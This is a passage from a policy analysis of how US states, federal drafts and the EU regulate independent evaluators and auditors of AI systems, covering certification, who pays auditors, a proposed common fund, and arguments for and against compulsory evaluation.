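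CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an earlier version offered developers much more. Suppose a family sues because a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. Under the earlier version, if a designated body had certified the chatbot, the court would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care, and the family would have had to prove otherwise. Under the final law, the court can weigh the audit with the other evidence. Because certification now protects developers less, they have less reason to seek an IVO, but also less reason to look for a lenient one. Legislators also dropped a plan for a state commission on AI standards and safety.

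In Larson's terms, California has given auditors a protected task and a state-backed title but few guaranteed customers. That could change, because Newsom asked a group of experts whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the companies developing the most powerful systems, and whether it should define what counts as an adequate audit. The group was due to report in November, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

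### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois instead began by creating demand for audits. SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires each large frontier developer to have an independent audit every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. California and New York also regulate frontier developers, but neither requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

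The auditor assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the law's requirements as including a published framework for catastrophic risks, transparency reports before new models go into use, and reports of critical safety incidents. An auditor might find, for instance, that a developer had published its framework on time but failed to report an incident. Because the audit checks only compliance, a developer could pass it and still have a dangerous model if its framework met the law's requirements but did not cover the danger.

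The Illinois law has detailed provisions on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports. But the overview of American legislation by Kalkar and colleagues lists no authority that would designate auditors there. The developer chooses its own auditor, and officials would probably examine that choice only if something went wrong. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation.

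Lawmakers clarified the qualifications for auditors after Anthropic, Republican senators, the state's emergency management agency and others raised concerns, The X Radio reported. They also postponed the law's effective date from 2027 to 2028. Anthropic, which will have to undergo these audits, therefore influenced the rules on who may carry them out. Its concern may have been reasonable, since an unqualified auditor with access to a developer's secrets would endanger the public as well as the developer.

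### Pilots, studies and federal bills

Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, lets the state's Department of Consumer Protection choose up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs) for a pilot. The IVOs will assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. Companies volunteer to be assessed, and those that pass can use the result as "evidentiary support" in civil cases, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Virginia's HB 797, from April, only asks a state commission to study whether IVOs would be feasible and useful.

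| Law | What it does to the occupation | Who judges competence | Must developers hire an evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Reserves some audits for registered auditors from 2029 | The audit firm, subject to complaints | No |
| California SB 813 | Creates an official title, with criteria due by 2028 | Government Operations Agency | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Creates yearly work from 2028 | The developer chooses, within legal requirements | Yes, if they are large frontier developers |
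| Connecticut HB 5222 | Gives up to five organisations official status in a pilot | Department of Consumer Protection | No |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | No |

An Ohio bill from December 2025 would let the state's attorney general withdraw an IVO's licence if its methods became obsolete, an idea missing from this table. Benchmarks can lose their value within months, so a licence based only on an evaluator's skill when it applied would soon mean little.

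No US federal law yet licenses or registers AI evaluators. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have NIST's AI centre license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to audit frontier models twice a year, and would override some state AI laws. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, which followed in July, IVOs licensed by the Department of Commerce would also carry out assessments every six months.

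By 4 December Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and the new version would not override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A rival draft, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear power stations. If Congress chose this approach, civil servants rather than a private profession would do some of the most important evaluation work.

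The June draft also dealt with liability, which the state laws mostly leave open. If a system passes an evaluation and later hurts someone, it is unclear whether the evaluator, the developer or the business using it should pay. Fathom argues that this uncertainty discourages people from becoming evaluators, and Shea Brown wants insurance designed for the profession. The draft would protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct, so it would protect even an evaluator that carelessly overlooked an obvious danger. The fear of being sued is one of the few pressures on evaluators to be strict, and protecting only those who followed a recognised method would preserve more of that pressure.

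### The European Union's scoring system

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the most capable general-purpose models, and its voluntary Code of Practice describes how. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models. They are exempt if a model is no riskier than a comparable one whose risks they have already assessed, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. A strict definition of "qualified" would raise the quality of outside evaluations, but it might also let more developers go without them.

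The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, has begun to define the term. In June 2026 it invited experts, through the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), to discuss what evaluators should have to show. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July, and on 21 October it published a report.

The AI Office wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators should understand the relevant field, such as biology or cybersecurity, know how to evaluate systemic risks, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants liked the proposal overall but asked for clarification of how the scoring would work and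 suggested changes to the criteria for financial and managerial independence.

A score can convey more than a licence, which an evaluator either has or lacks. Someone who left a developer last year may know more about its systems than any rival evaluator but also be less independent of it. Separate scores for expertise and independence would show both. A combined score could hide a serious conflict of interest by offsetting it with great expertise.

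The AI Office chose participants for their experience of evaluating models or their work on AI governance. Some of the people who helped refine the criteria may therefore be scored under them. California's working groups will have the same problem, which is hard to avoid when few people understand the subject. The European Commission says its views may change as the field develops, so evaluators can't yet treat the October report as settled.

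The proposal matters because the AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information. Some included questions about independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A developer that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine, and if the information is inadequate, the Commission can run its own evaluation of the model. The scoring proposal does not cover the experts the Commission would appoint for that evaluation. The AI Office is also seeking advice on embedded evaluators, the subject of another European Commission *Call for participants*.

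### Who should pay

Both California laws let the company being assessed pay the evaluator. SB 813 allows payment at "reasonable market rates" but forbids any fee that depends on the result. Under AB 1405, reasonable pay for an audit is not in itself a conflict of interest. In Illinois, the developer hires its own auditor.

Banning fees that depend on the result does not deal with next year's contract. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from one developer. It expects a 90% chance of keeping the contract after a favourable report and a 60% chance after a critical one. The critical report then costs the evaluator, on average:

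(0.90 − 0.60) × $2 million = $600,000

The evaluator would lose this money even though its fee for the current report is fixed. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that some evaluators admit to choosing their words carefully so that developers will invite them back. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN told Fathom that people will always suspect a "pay-for-play business" of partiality, so accreditors should supervise audit firms.

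California will designate evaluators and let companies choose among them. Credit rating agencies worked under a similar arrangement before 2008. They had a government designation, as Kalkar and colleagues note, but the banks that paid for the ratings could shop around for a lenient agency. Investors relied on these ratings when they bought securities backed by risky mortgages. The ratings proved wrong when the housing market collapsed and the securities lost their value.

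The comparison has limits. Banks shopped for ratings because investors relied on them, but nobody in California has to ask for an IVO's report. The danger will grow if insurers, courts or large customers treat such a report as proof that a system is safe. A recognised title is meant to encourage that kind of trust, so it could make the payment problem worse unless someone other than the developer chooses the evaluator.

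### A common fund, step by step

Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies should pay for evaluations but have no say in who carries them out. They use the example of an AI tutor that an education company has built on another firm's model. Under their plan, the evaluation would work roughly like this:

1. Lawmakers decide which uses are risky enough to need an IVO. The same model might need one when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails.
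2. The law makes companies pay a fee into a common fund in advance. The fee depends on how much work the evaluation will involve. Frontier developers pay first, and businesses that use AI join as the system grows.
3. An oversight body designates IVOs for particular kinds of work. One that can assess classroom tutors cannot automatically assess hacking skills.
4. A separately governed fund administrator invites suitable IVOs to bid. Each bidder submits a plan that states the question, the version of the tutor, the methods and the evidence it needs.
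5. A committee whose members serve fixed terms chooses among the bids. It compares prices only among bidders that are technically good enough. The education company may object that an IVO has a conflict of interest or lacks a skill, but it cannot choose a replacement.
6. The administrator pays the IVO as it completes agreed stages of the work. The IVO earns no more for a favourable result or for finding extra faults.
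7. If the company disputes a finding, a second IVO or group of IVOs reviews it, and the fund's reserve covers the cost. An arbitrator settles disputes about access to information.
8. The oversight body later inspects a selection of evaluations, some at random and others because the stakes are high or someone has complained. An IVO that drew unsupported conclusions must redo the analysis at its own expense and may lose its designation.

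The finished report serves as evidence for regulators, courts and buyers, who make decisions such as whether schools may use the tutor. If the company has withheld something important, the IVO can conclude that there is not enough evidence to judge, which would stop the company from getting a clean report by hiding the worst data. IVOs could not sell advice to the companies they evaluate. AB 1405 is more lenient, because it bars auditors from examining work they helped to design or run but does not ban all consulting for the same client.

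The best evidence for such a fund is the randomised trial that Raji and colleagues cited in 2022, in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them. Kalkar and colleagues offer less direct precedents. American companies pay fees to support the board that oversees their auditors, but they still choose and pay the auditors. Drug companies have paid fees towards the US government's reviews of their products since 1992, but government staff do the reviews. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust for the board that hears appeals against its decisions on users' posts, and the board still relies on Meta to add money.

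A common fund also makes IVOs depend on its administrator for work. The administrator could favour familiar evaluators or avoid those with a reputation for causing trouble. Kalkar and colleagues try to limit this with published rules, rotation between qualified IVOs, and a yearly audit of the fund. These safeguards need people to run them, and most of the bodies in the plan do not exist yet.

Anthropic has endorsed pooling money, according to Jefferson Public Radio, so developers might not oppose it. Illinois will charge large developers fees under SB 315, but the money covers the cost of administering the law and does not pay the auditors. A state that already collects such fees could extend them to pay for audits without building a new system all at once.

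### The case against compulsory evaluation

Whoever pays for evaluation, lawmakers must still decide whether to make it compulsory. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires it. Assessors may then struggle to persuade the company to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan thinks that voluntary tests can also be for show, and that strong legal requirements prevent this.

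What happened under New York's hiring law supports both of them. Employers bought a cheap calculation that satisfied the rules, and some auditors supplied figures unrelated to real applicants. But that law had weak enforcement and did not require auditors to be qualified. Illinois has requirements for auditors and much larger penalties. Its audits will still examine compliance, so a developer could do only what the text of the law requires. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading companies release a new model about every two months. At that rate, a developer could release six models between yearly audits.

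The shortage of evaluators is a stronger argument against broad mandates than against Illinois's. If ten companies qualified as large frontier developers, Illinois would need ten audits a year, and there would be twenty assessments under July's FRONTIER bill. A few dozen organisations might manage that, although each audit could need experts in cybersecurity, privacy and mental health. They could not evaluate every business that uses AI. In one survey cited by Kalkar and colleagues, 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one part of the business.

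Mandates can also give more power to people who are already close to the industry. When few evaluators qualify, the same people may write the criteria, meet them and win the work. SB 813 requires IVOs to report funding changes that affect their independence. These reports would help with Bak-Coleman's complaint about donors who have stakes in AI companies, but only if an IVO knows what its donors own and chooses not to redact it as a trade secret. Voluntary arrangements don't avoid the problem, because the developer chooses the evaluator.

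Kalkar and colleagues object instead that lawmakers are requiring the wrong evaluations. The audits in Illinois and in the summer's federal proposals concern catastrophic risks from frontier models. A draft bill that Anthropic sent to Congress would allow government action only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe, such as one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An AI tutor that teaches children false history or a chatbot that gives tenants bad advice would not meet that threshold. If nearly all the guaranteed money goes to evaluating catastrophic risks, evaluators will train for those and neglect more common harms.

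However, there are reasons to begin with catastrophes. They may be irreversible, only a few companies need watching, and existing laws on discrimination, medicine and consumer protection already cover some everyday harms. A wider mandate would also probably bring work to Kalkar and colleagues' employers.

Their wider mandate would also require the kinds of evaluation that evaluators currently do least well. Anka Reuel told NPR that results vary more as an evaluation expands from a model to a whole system and then to several AI agents working together. "It's a mess," she said. Evaluating an AI tutor in a real classroom would measure what parents care about, but the result would be harder to reproduce than a score on a biology test. If the law required both, an evaluator could defend the biology score more easily in court.

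Kalkar and colleagues therefore want the rules introduced in stages. At first, an oversight body would check only what it can already judge, such as an IVO's expertise and the quality of its records. It would require particular methods only after researchers had shown that they work. Until then, IVOs would have to say when no reliable method exists for a question. This approach would avoid making bad tests compulsory, but lawmakers would have to accept some official reports whose main finding is that nobody yet knows how to measure the risk.
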